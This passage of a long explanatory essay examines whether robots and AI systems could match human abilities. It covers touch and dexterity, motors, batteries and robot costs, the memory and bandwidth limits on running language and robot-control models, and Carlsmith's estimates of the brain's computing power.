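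Brooks's evidence that touch matters includes two videos from the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson's laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing, because most learn to convert what they sense now directly into the next movement, whereas he thinks people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. He has long experience in robotics, but he also has a commercial interest in the question because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots.

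Figure argues that a humanoid can learn directly from video of everyday life because it sees and moves much as a person does. Tesla has workers wear five cameras on a helmet and backpack while they do simple tasks. Christian Hubicki, a roboticist at FAMU-FSU, suggested that several camera angles probably capture details such as the positions of the finger joints. Position data doesn't include force, but a robot can still apply it. If software sets the fingers to close to a 5-centimetre gap around a glass 6 centimetres wide, the motors will keep squeezing. The robot can then learn by trial and error how far to close its fingers.

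Another objection, from a reader of the essay, was that a woman born without a sense of touch lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could find the right object in a bag pocket they can't see into. A robot might manage that with a camera in its hand. A second reader suggested that a machine trained without touch from the start could learn to rely on other signals. Brooks did not object to other sensors, only to using ordinary cameras alone. A third reader compared touch with language, which many people had thought no machine could master without experience of the world, but conceded that robots lack comparable data.

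The match experiment shows that a skilled person becomes slow and clumsy without touch, though the woman did light the match. It can't show what a robot that never had touch could learn. Results since the essay favour video more than Brooks expected. Figure's and NVIDIA's robots did much better after training on records of human behaviour. But Figure tested only simple chores such as folding towels. Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, had already explained that folding is possible without touch because it needs little force at the wrist and only a simple pinch, and tolerates errors of 1 to 3 centimetres. Nobody has shown that a robot trained only on video can light a match at human speed.

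The companies seem to expect touch to matter. Tesla has put touch sensors in its robot hands since at least the second generation, and 1X covers its newest hand with a pressure-sensing skin, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*.

### Motors, gears and falls

A joint needs torque, or turning force, which is force multiplied by distance from the pivot. Holding a 5-kilogram bag at arm's length, 0.6 metres from the shoulder, takes about 29 newton-metres, not counting the arm's own weight. Torque density, the torque that a motor and its gears provide per kilogram, matters especially in an arm or leg, because the shoulder, for example, also has to lift the motors at the elbow and wrist.

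Small electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, so most robots use gears. With a gear ratio of 100 to 1, a motor that gives 0.5 newton-metres at 3,000 turns a minute will give nearly 50 newton-metres at 30 turns a minute. But anyone pushing on the joint has to spin the motor 100 times as fast as the joint turns, which makes the motor's resistance to being sped up feel 100², or 10,000, times as great. An outside push can hardly move such a joint (it has poor back-drivability), so it won't readily give way if it traps someone's hand.

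A gear ratio of 10 to 1 reduces the multiplier to 100, but the motor must supply ten times the torque, so it must be larger or run hotter. Muscles have no gears, and tendons stretch like springs. Robots can imitate this by measuring force and relaxing the motor. Honda's hand, for example, detects when a finger hits an obstacle at 1.23 metres a second and changes its control to absorb the blow.

Motors also use electricity and heat up when they hold a load still, which is probably why Honda limits full fingertip force to 150 seconds. None of these engineering compromises prevents a robot arm from matching a human arm's strength. Industrial arms far exceed it, although they are much heavier.

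Walking near people is harder. Brooks explains that most humanoids balance by making quick corrections with powerful motors, and that when one falls, its legs can strike whatever is in the way. He advises staying at least 3 metres from a full-sized walking robot. He argues that small robots give a false sense of safety, because doubling every dimension makes a robot eight times as heavy. The energy of a fall grows even faster, since the robot also falls twice as far. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.9 metres releases about 530 joules, sixteen times as much as a half-sized copy.

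A reply from Agility Robotics' side described a 24-month plan for a robot safe enough to work beside people in industry. Until then, the company's robots can work behind barriers. In Jim Fan's test, the householder is at work while the robot cleans, so the robot can also be kept apart from people. Harnad's T3 doesn't allow this separation because the robot has to live among people. A wheeled base with a low centre of mass avoids most falls, but it can't climb stairs.

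### Batteries

A robot's running time is its battery capacity divided by its average power. When Tesla presented an Optimus prototype in 2022, it gave the battery as 2.3 kilowatt-hours and the power as about 100 watts at rest and 500 watts in brisk walking. Continuous walking would therefore empty the battery in

2,300 watt-hours / 500 watts = 4.6 hours

If the robot spent half its time at each level, its average power would be 300 watts and the battery would last 7.7 hours. Lifting and heavy use of the on-board computer would shorten that. A robot that took nine hours to do a household's cleaning and cooking would need one recharge, which would easily fit into the day.

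A person who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day uses about 2.8 kilowatt-hours, an average of 116 watts, including the brain. A robot that worked for sixteen hours at 300 watts and rested for eight at 100 watts would use 5.6 kilowatt-hours, twice as much. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 84 cents a day, so energy is a small part of the cost of a robot.

The main limit on a robot's stamina is the weight of its battery. Body fat stores about 10 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, and a battery pack stores about 0.2. Muscles convert only about a quarter of that energy into movement, while motors might convert three-quarters, but fat still delivers about seventeen times as much work per kilogram. A battery for the full day would weigh about 28 kilograms. Robots can recharge or swap batteries instead, so they have less stamina than a person mainly on long jobs away from a power supply.

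### Price and reliability

Some humanoids now cost less than many cars. The Chinese company Unitree launched its G1 at $16,000 in 2024 and the smaller R1 at $5,900 in 2025, while 1X launched NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month. Both Unitree robots are the size of a child, and their basic versions lack working fingers, so the low prices don't include the hardest part. The parts for the second-generation Optimus, a full-sized robot with hands, cost about $55,000, according to a rough outside estimate by The Business Engineer.

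Motors, gears and the screws that drive the limbs are usually the most expensive group of parts, because a humanoid needs so many of them. Many come from China, and Tesla still depends on Chinese suppliers for several Optimus components, according to KultureGeek. Meanwhile, the United States has restricted imports of foreign humanoids.

Brooks doubts that robot prices can keep falling as computer chip prices did, because a robot that lifts real loads can't shrink indefinitely (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). He suggests that today's robots might be four times as large as necessary, so prices might eventually fall to a quarter of their current level. That is a reasonable limit on savings from using less material, but larger factories and simpler assembly could also lower prices.

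Short working life adds to the cost. Humanoid makers rarely publish the average time between failures, but a long one is hard to achieve with many motors. If the two hands contain 50 motors and each fails once in 50,000 hours on average, one of them will fail about every 1,000 hours, or every 125 eight-hour working days. For the hands to run 2,000 hours between failures, each motor would have to average 100,000 hours. Tesla reportedly plans to lease its first commercial robots to warehouses before selling any, partly so that it can take them back for mechanical improvements.

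A robot that needs a new tendon every few months could still pass a test of ability if someone else did the repairs, so wear and price mostly affect whether anyone could afford to use it. But nobody has yet built a skin that is sensitive, fast and durable over a whole hand, so a robot can't have one today at any price, although no known physical law prevents it.

### What people can do with the same body

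Remote control tests the hardware directly, because a person does the thinking while the body stays the same. In 2024, researchers at Stanford built Mobile ALOHA, a wheeled robot with two arms and two-fingered grippers, for about $32,000. With a person controlling it, the robot cooked several dishes, did laundry and loaded a dishwasher. Rivière and Denain placed cooking in their lowest class for autonomous robots, so a lack of fingers can't explain the gap between the autonomous and remote-controlled results.

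Surgery offers stronger evidence that a person can do precise, dexterous work without feeling the object at the time. Surgeons have performed millions of operations with the da Vinci robot, mostly using versions that gave no force feedback. They judge force partly by watching the tissue stretch. This doesn't show that a robot could learn the same skill from pictures, because the instruments suit a narrow set of tasks and the surgeons have a lifetime of experience with touch.

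When a person completes a task by operating a robot remotely, the robot's body must be capable of that task. A failure is weaker evidence, because the controls may be at fault. Operators find it hard to direct individual fingers, and most can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists. Performance under remote control therefore shows the least the hardware can do, and it is already well above what robots do on their own.

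Aaron Dollar, a professor of mechanical engineering at Yale, reaches a similar conclusion. In Fast Company Middle East, he calls the humanoid shape "somewhat of a red herring" because researchers haven't made practical dexterity reliable on simpler machines either. Better hands would let robots do more jobs, and better touch would improve the recordings they learn from. But without better learning, a robot with human-quality hands would still fail at many chores that a person can already do by controlling a pair of grippers.

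## Running the models in real time, in data centres and on robots

Current data-centre hardware can easily run a language model fast enough for a typed conversation. At 10 tokens a second, Llama-3.1-405B needs less than 1 per cent of one H100's arithmetic speed, but storing its parameters takes eleven H100s. Long conversations need more memory, because the model's stored record of the conversation grows with every token. Robots have less time to respond, since their motors need new commands hundreds of times a second. The best computers that fit inside them also have only about a twelfth of an H100's memory bandwidth. Many robot makers therefore pair a large, slow model with a small, fast one.

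### Memory before arithmetic

Llama needs 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one token, at 2 FLOP for each of its 405 billion parameters. Producing ten tokens a second, which is faster than most people read, takes 8.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s.

The chips must also fetch every parameter from memory, because only a tiny fraction of the model fits beside the arithmetic units. At 2 bytes per parameter, Llama takes up 810 gigabytes. It generates tokens one at a time, so the chips must fetch all 810 gigabytes again for each token.

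| Resource | One conversation at 10 tokens a second | One H100 | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8.1 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 0.008 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8,100 gigabytes a second | 3,350 gigabytes a second | 2.4 |
| Memory capacity | 810 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes | 11 |

Serving a single conversation would leave the arithmetic units idle nearly all the time. Providers avoid this waste by batching, which means fetching each parameter once and using it for a token in many conversations. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token on one chip as

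time = the larger of p × N / B and 2 × N × b / C

where p is the number of bytes per parameter, N the number of parameters, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of conversations in the batch and C the arithmetic speed. The two terms are equal when b = p × C / (2 × B), which is about 295 for an H100 at 16 bits. Up to that point, the chip can serve more conversations in almost the same time.

Storing the parameters at lower precision reduces the traffic. At 4 bits per parameter, Llama shrinks to about 203 gigabytes and fits on three H100s, though rounding the parameters that coarsely can make the model worse.

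Mixture-of-experts models also reduce the traffic. For each token, DeepSeek-V3's chips read only the 37 billion parameters in use, or 74 gigabytes at 16 bits, about an eleventh of Llama's traffic. The chips still need enough memory to hold all 671 billion. Batching reduces the saving, because different conversations use different experts. If a model has 128 experts in each layer and sends each token to 4 of them at random, a single conversation uses 3 per cent of the experts per token, but a batch of a hundred conversations uses 96 per cent.

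A provider can speed up each reply by dividing the parameters among more chips, but the chips then have to combine their results several times in every layer. With Llama's dimensions, Erdil's simplified formula gives a top speed of about 92 tokens a second on 61 H100s. Adding more chips would slow replies down because the chips would spend more time waiting for one another. Erdil's rule of thumb, based on the speeds of smaller models, predicts 56 tokens a second for a model of Llama's size. Leading providers achieved similar speeds, compared with about 0.9 tokens a second for a person typing 40 words a minute.

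### The key-value cache

To compare a new token with the earlier ones, each layer of a language model needs a key for every earlier token, which it matches against the new token, and a value, which holds the information to pass on if they match. The model stores these numbers in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. The size of the cache per token is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

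where the 2 counts the key and the value, and a head is one of several comparisons that a layer makes in parallel. For Llama this comes to 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2, or about 516,000 bytes. It would be sixteen times larger if Meta had not made Llama's 128 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values, a design that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes.

| Conversation | Tokens, both sides | Llama's cache |
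|---|---|---|
| Fifteen-minute test with 22 messages, all at the 300-character limit | 1,700 | 0.9 gigabytes |
| 10,000 tokens from each side | 20,000 | 10 gigabytes |
| Llama's maximum length | 131,000 | 68 gigabytes |
| One hour of typing a day for six months | 580,000 | 300 gigabytes |
| Weekly 500-word letters in both directions for fifty years | 3.5 million | 1,800 gigabytes |

Batching doesn't reduce this burden, because each conversation has its own cache. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and Llama's parameters leave 470 of that for caches. That is enough for more than 500 of the fifteen-minute tests, but only six conversations of the maximum length. At $2 per chip-hour, the sixteen chips cost $32 an hour. Split among 295 short conversations, that is 11 cents an hour each, and split among six long ones, it is more than $5 an hour each.

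The six-month conversation would be more than four times as long as Llama's maximum input. It would also take more arithmetic, because by Erdil's formula, comparing a new token with 580,000 earlier ones takes about six times as many operations as the rest of the network. At 10 tokens a second, the total would still be only about 6 per cent of one H100's peak speed, so memory would again run out first.

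Newer designs have much smaller caches. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists an open model with 117 billion parameters whose cache takes about 74,000 bytes per token, a seventh of Llama's. Another, with 32 billion parameters, starts with a fixed store of about 400 megabytes and adds 6,000 bytes per token. Six months of daily conversation would take 43 gigabytes in the larger model and about 4 in the smaller one. A model that can store a long conversation may still fail to find the right detail in it.

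### Remembering for months

A program can replace older conversation in its cache with summaries. If it reduced each day's 3,200 tokens to 200, six months would come to 36,000 tokens, well within Llama's limit. But the program has to choose what to keep before it receives the judge's later questions, and a judge could ask about a joke that it left out.

Retrieval keeps the full text outside the model, where six months of conversation takes up only about 2 megabytes. When a message arrives, a search program finds related passages and adds them to the model's input. Adding 2,000 tokens takes about a gigabyte of Llama's cache. Retrieval works well for a question such as "What did I say my sister was called?" but less well when the relevant evidence is scattered or uses different words from the question, as when a judge asks whether the witness has become more cheerful since the spring.

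A developer could also update the parameters by training the model on the conversation. For Llama, one pass through 580,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about an hour at the speed one of Meta's H100s sustained, although training needs far more memory than one chip has. Running the updated model is a larger burden than training it, because a full set of updated parameters for one judge takes another 810 gigabytes and the provider can no longer batch that conversation with others. Training a small set of extra parameters instead avoids most of this burden. But one pass doesn't guarantee that the model will recall a fact, and further training can damage its other abilities.

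A months-long test needs little more hardware than a short one if the program uses summaries and retrieval. Controlled tests so far have lasted fifteen minutes or less, so they provide no evidence on whether a program could use them well enough to stay consistent under months of questioning.

### Thinking time

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, usually hidden from the user, before they answer. Each hidden token takes about as much computing as a visible one, so a 23-token reply with 1,400 tokens of reasoning takes about 60 times as much as the reply alone.

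In a typed test, a model can reason before replying without the judge necessarily noticing a delay. A person typing 40 words a minute takes 26 seconds to write a 23-token reply, and in that time a model running at 56 tokens a second can produce more than 1,400 tokens. Without reasoning, the model would finish the reply in 0.4 seconds, which is suspiciously fast, so Jones and Bergen's software delayed the programs' replies. Reasoning for 20,000 tokens would still be a problem because it would take six minutes, longer than the whole of Turing's game. Spoken conversation leaves much less time for reasoning, because people usually start to answer within a second.

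Delay matters even more in physical work, where objects can keep moving while the computer calculates. A glass that slips from a robot's hand falls nearly 8 centimetres in an eighth of a second. In Apple's trials, the arm could wait for Claude Opus 5.5 to reason because the cups and tools stayed still.

### A slow planner and a fast controller

Figure's *Helix* divides the work of controlling a robot between two networks. The planner, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, runs 7 to 9 times a second. It converts a camera image, the positions of the wrists and fingers, and a command in words into a list of numbers that represents what the robot should do. The controller has only 80 million parameters and runs 200 times a second. It uses the planner's latest list, along with newer images and positions, to set targets for the fingers, wrists, head and torso.

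The networks run on separate chips inside the robot, and neither waits for the other. The planner keeps overwriting its list in shared memory, and the controller uses whatever is there. The controller therefore always combines slightly outdated instructions with a current view of the scene. Figure included the same time lag in training so that the controller would learn to work with it.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version that adds a third network, with 10 million parameters, which runs 1,000 times a second to handle balance and contact. Figure trained this network in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once to imitate over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. The network replaced about 110,000 lines of hand-written code.

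The memory traffic shows why the division helps. At 16 bits per parameter, reading each network once per run requires:

| Network | Parameters | Runs per second | Gigabytes read per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 7 billion | About 8 | 112 |
| Controller (first version) | 80 million | 200 | 32 |
| Balance network | 10 million | 1,000 | 20 |

Running the planner 200 times a second would take 2,800 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, most of what an H100 has. At the speeds they actually run, the three networks together need only 164 gigabytes a second.

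The same idea can work within one model. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) presents a drone whose model issues steering commands about 20 times a second but describes the scene in sentences only about 6 times a second. If the model had to write a description before every command, it would steer only about 6 times a second.

### Computers that fit inside a robot

NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Thor, on sale since August 2025, is one of the most powerful computers made for robots. 1X and Boston Dynamics are among the companies that have adopted it, according to Verdict's *Nvidia announces Jetson T3000 and T2000 edge AI modules*. In *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI*, Maheshwari (2025) lists 128 gigabytes of memory, 273 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth and a power draw of 40 to 130 watts. The advertised speed of 2,070 trillion operations a second applies only to 4-bit arithmetic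 that skips zeros. At 16 bits without that shortcut, the speed is about 258 trillion operations a second, a quarter of an H100's.

Thor's weak point is its memory bandwidth. It has up to 7.5 times the computing speed of its predecessor, Orin, but according to NVIDIA's specifications its bandwidth is only a third higher, at about 273 gigabytes a second compared with 204.8. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) calculates that one robot model needs at least 108 milliseconds per decision on a desktop graphics chip with 1,792 gigabytes a second of bandwidth, and at least 340 on Thor, although Thor's arithmetic is slightly faster on paper. The desktop chip is rated at 575 watts, which is more than the Optimus prototype used when walking briskly.

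Llama-3.1-405B doesn't fit on Thor even at 4 bits. Maheshwari reports 12.6 tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, in a test with up to eight requests at once. At 4 bits, the 70-billion-parameter model could produce at most about 8 tokens a second in a single conversation, still far faster than typing. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, suit robots better because a robot usually serves only one person. The open model with 117 billion parameters uses 5.7 billion per token, or 2.9 gigabytes at 4 bits. If Helix's three networks took 164 gigabytes a second of Thor's bandwidth, the remaining 109 would allow up to 38 tokens a second of conversation. A robot could therefore talk and move at the same time using one on-board computer, although neither the 70-billion-parameter model nor the 117-billion-parameter model has passed a controlled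 text test.

Larger control models would soon exceed Thor's capacity. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) calculated how fast versions of π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, could run. On Thor, the original 2.7-billion-parameter model could make 19 decisions a second, a 9-billion-parameter version 3.9 and a 17-billion-parameter version 2.1. An 81-billion-parameter version would not fit on Thor, but could make nearly 10 decisions a second on a B100, a newer data-centre chip than the H100. These speeds are theoretical limits, and the one optimised implementation the group checked reached 73 to 83 per cent of the predicted speed.

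Remembering past images also takes a lot of memory and slows a robot's decisions. π0 acts only on what it sees now. Jiang and colleagues calculated that storing past images would add about 13 megabytes to its cache at each step, and that with 1,000 past steps Thor would make only 1.3 decisions a second. Storing one step a second through eight hours of housework would take about 380 gigabytes, three times Thor's memory. A robot that must remember where it put the scissors that morning therefore needs summaries or retrieval even more than a chatbot does.

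### Getting more from the same chip

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, ran 18 open robot models on Thor. One decision took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds, and the number of parameters explained only 9 per cent of the variation. The number of steps a model needed to generate its movements mattered more. The slowest model, VLA-0, generates 208 tokens to specify eight movements. Two models that reasoned before acting spent about 91 per cent of their time on the reasoning.

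Slow models can keep up if they produce long chunks of movements. The robot in this test carried out 20 movements a second, so a chunk of 50 lasted two and a half seconds. But a robot that finishes a chunk before looking again can't react if someone moves the cup in the meantime. Even with chunks, only 10 of the 19 configurations that Xu and colleagues tested produced movements fast enough.

Software improvements, including 4-bit parameters, cut the time for π0.5 from 318 to 44 milliseconds. The movements stayed similar to the originals, but that alone doesn't show that the robot would still complete its task. Faster calculation also doesn't necessarily save battery power. *LoopQ* (2026) measured the energy Thor used over complete simulated tasks and found that lower precision never reduced it.

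### Computing over a network

A robot can instead send its camera images to a larger computer and receive movements in return. Jiang and colleagues calculated the time for one decision by π0, including the transfer:

| Computer | Connection | Time for one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Thor, on the robot | None | 53 milliseconds |
| B100 server nearby | Wi-Fi 7 | 8 milliseconds |
| B100 server nearby | 5G | 28 milliseconds |
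| B100 server nearby | 4G | 73 milliseconds |

Over good Wi-Fi, the server is six times faster than Thor, even including transfer time, and it can run much larger models. A distant data centre can lose this speed advantage, since the slow cloud connection that Jiang and colleagues consider adds 100 milliseconds each way. The calculation also assumes a steady connection, but in a house the signal may drop out while the robot is carrying a pan of hot water. Residents also may not want video of their home sent elsewhere.

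Having the robot control its own balance and grip while a server does the planning would reduce the danger. Jiang and colleagues found that splitting π0 in this way was usually slower than running all of it on Thor, because the server had to send the robot a cache of about 15 megabytes for each decision. Sending it took 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G. The part of π0 that generates movements needs the whole cache. Helix's planner passes on a single list of numbers, which would take only kilobytes if it had a few thousand entries. A robot with that design could therefore use a remote planner and still control its hands if the connection failed.

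## How much computing would do the work of a brain

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates that a computer performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably fast enough to do everything a human brain does. One H100 peaks at almost exactly that speed and rents for about $2 an hour. The estimate is for running a finished system, and creating the software for it may be much harder than building the computer. Simulating a real brain cell by cell could take far more computing, but a lack of measurements limits that work more than computing speed does.

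Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when AI might match people. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate the computing needed for any cognitive task a person can do, including the brain's share of physical tasks. His figures therefore apply to a full cognitive model, not just a program for the text test.

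### Counting the brain's signals

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals through branches called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a fibre to synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There the spike can release chemicals that make the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight, which works much like a parameter in an artificial network.

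Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts these events. He argues that a process inside a cell affects what the brain can do only if it changes the signals that the cell sends. A model that reproduced the signals could therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The computing needed for the synapses is

synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike

which gives

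- low estimate: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- high estimate: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

The number of synapses comes from multiplying about 86 billion neurons by roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. At one binary digit per synapse, the brain's storage would match the top of the range Turing quoted.

Because spikes take energy, Carlsmith uses a much lower firing rate than the 10 or even 100 spikes a second per neuron that many earlier writers assumed. He cites a 2003 calculation by Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Lennie put the average in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, at 0.16 spikes a second. Recordings may show higher rates because they tend to pick up the most active cells. If neurons did average 10 spikes a second, the top of the range would rise to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

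One FLOP per spike is enough for the simplest model, in which the computer adds the synapse's weight to a running total for the receiving neuron. It can skip the multiplication that a language model needs, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The higher figure of 100 FLOP allows for complications such as the rise and fall of a synapse's effect over about 20 milliseconds. One earlier estimate allowed 40 FLOP for that.

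A model also has to calculate when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the computer may have to repeat this calculation at every time step, whether or not any spikes have arrived. The total for 10¹¹ neurons depends on how detailed the model is:

| Model of a neuron | Work per neuron | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit in an artificial neural network | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
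| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 13 FLOP every millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁷ |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model calculates the flow of charged atoms through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith thinks it is more detailed than the brain's abilities require, so he uses the computing it needs as the top of his range for firing calculations. That range is then the same as the one for synapses, and it is so wide that adding the two together hardly changes it.

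Several of the experts thought learning would only about double the computing needed. They favoured a learning rule that needs about as much computing as the one that trains artificial networks. The total would triple if training takes six operations for every two in running. Some changes in the brain are also too slow to need much computing. In one study of adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of the small spines on which many synapses sit disappeared or formed in two weeks.

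### Checks from vision, energy and communication

Carlsmith's summary of the study, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), gives the results of the other three methods. The functional method takes the computing needed by a program that already does the work of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that first processes what a person sees. He estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does would take 10⁹ calculations a second. The brain is between a thousand and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares their weight, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure therefore implies 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the whole brain.

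But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. For instance, it can anticipate where a moving object will be and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict its output more fully use about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith gives these higher figures little weight because those networks may use far more computing than the job requires, and because the retina is more specialised than most of the brain.

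His other functional estimate starts from EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts pictures into categories. It uses 10⁹ FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so keeping up with a person takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. In his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that a network would need 100 times as much computing to recognise pictures as well as people do. He also assumes that the task occupies 1 per cent of the visual cortex, which has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. The task then takes up between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain, and the whole brain comes to

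10¹⁰ × 100 / 0.001 = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

or ten times that with the smaller share. He calls the two assumptions "very made-up". With other plausible values, the result ranges from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷.

The limit method uses physics to look for a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing one binary digit, or bit, releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature this is

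1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules

The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most

20 / (3.0 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

An ideal computer with the same power supply as the brain could reach 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each operation erased only one bit. That would fall to about 10²¹ if each operation erased eight bits, and to about 10¹⁹ with the multiplying circuits in today's chips.

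None of these figures is a strict upper bound on what a computer would need. The brain may work in ways that erase few bits but take many FLOP to imitate, and in theory a machine can do very complex calculations while erasing almost no bits. Still, several of Carlsmith's experts were confident that the brain's hardware is too inefficient to get close to the limit.

The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information internally. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how many connections the brain's signals cross each second and compared this with supercomputers' results on a standard test. Supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP for each connection they cross in the test, and at that ratio the brain would perform between 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The computer scientist Paul Christiano made a looser comparison with a single V100, an NVIDIA chip older than the A100,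 which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not vet either estimate.

| Method | Estimate for the whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from Moravec's retina figure | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, from neural networks that model the retina | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, from picture recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | At most 7 × 10²¹, with one bit erased per operation |
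| Communication | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

### One chip, without the software

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹. He stresses that these are judgements and that neuroscientists disagree on the answer. The people he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures, since some came to him through recommendations and professional connections.

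The older estimates fall in the same region. Moravec's own 1988 total was 10¹⁴ calculations a second. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 trillion connections by 200 calculations a second to get 2 × 10¹⁶. In 2005 he gave 10¹⁹ as an upper bound for simulating a particular personality. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because many published estimates multiply the number of synapses by firing rates, and all of those would be wrong if that method were wrong.

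When Carlsmith wrote, a V100 cost about $10,000 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s took ten of them. Two or three H100s would reach the same speed for about $5 an hour if they sustained 40 per cent of their peak, as Meta's chips did. Reaching 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of the mechanistic range, would take about 250 H100s and cost about $500 an hour. An H100 uses up to 1,700 watts, and at that rate even the smallest of these systems would use about 200 times as much power as a brain.

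Llama-3.1-405B needs 8 × 10¹² FLOP/s to write ten tokens a second, slightly less than the bottom of the mechanistic range, and it has passed a five-minute text test. This is consistent with Carlsmith's figures, since such a short chat requires only a fraction of what a brain can do. Thor, NVIDIA's robot computer, performs about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 16 bits, which is within the range. If the lower estimates are right, a computer that fits inside a robot could already do the arithmetic needed for a whole brain's work.

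All of these comparisons concern how much computing would be enough. Carlsmith compares his method to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many are enough but not how few a better design would need. He also says repeatedly that the computer must have the right software. Data centres contain millions of chips as fast as his central estimate, but none of them does everything a person can, so something other than speed is evidently missing.

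### Do dendrites compute?

The best evidence for a much higher figure comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, whose 2020 preprint Carlsmith discusses. Simple models treat dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body. Beniaguev and colleagues took a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex, fed it random input and trained neural networks to predict its spikes to the millisecond. Small networks failed, and the one that succeeded had seven layers, each with 128 channels.

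That network performs about 10 million multiplications and 10 million additions for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. A brain with 10¹¹ such neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times Carlsmith's central estimate. Most of the difficulty of imitating the neuron came from the NMDA receptor, a receptor in the dendrites whose effect depends on the local voltage. When the researchers removed it from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could imitate the neuron.

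Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound, because a better search might find a smaller one. They also required it to reproduce the cell's exact voltage and the timing of individual spikes, and the brain's abilities may not depend on that much precision. Carlsmith adds that the computing needed to predict a system is different from the computing the system does. For example, forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing a real neuron directly by teaching it to recognise handwritten digits, which a network of that size can do. Christiano was very sceptical that a neuron could learn this.

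Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that the tree-like shape of dendrites limits how much they can compute, because each branch can combine only the signals that reach it. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs and a threshold-like operation takes 10 FLOP, adding up the inputs and applying the operation once takes 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own operation, raises the total only to 1,120. Even with as many operations as inputs, the total rises to only about 11 times the original figure.

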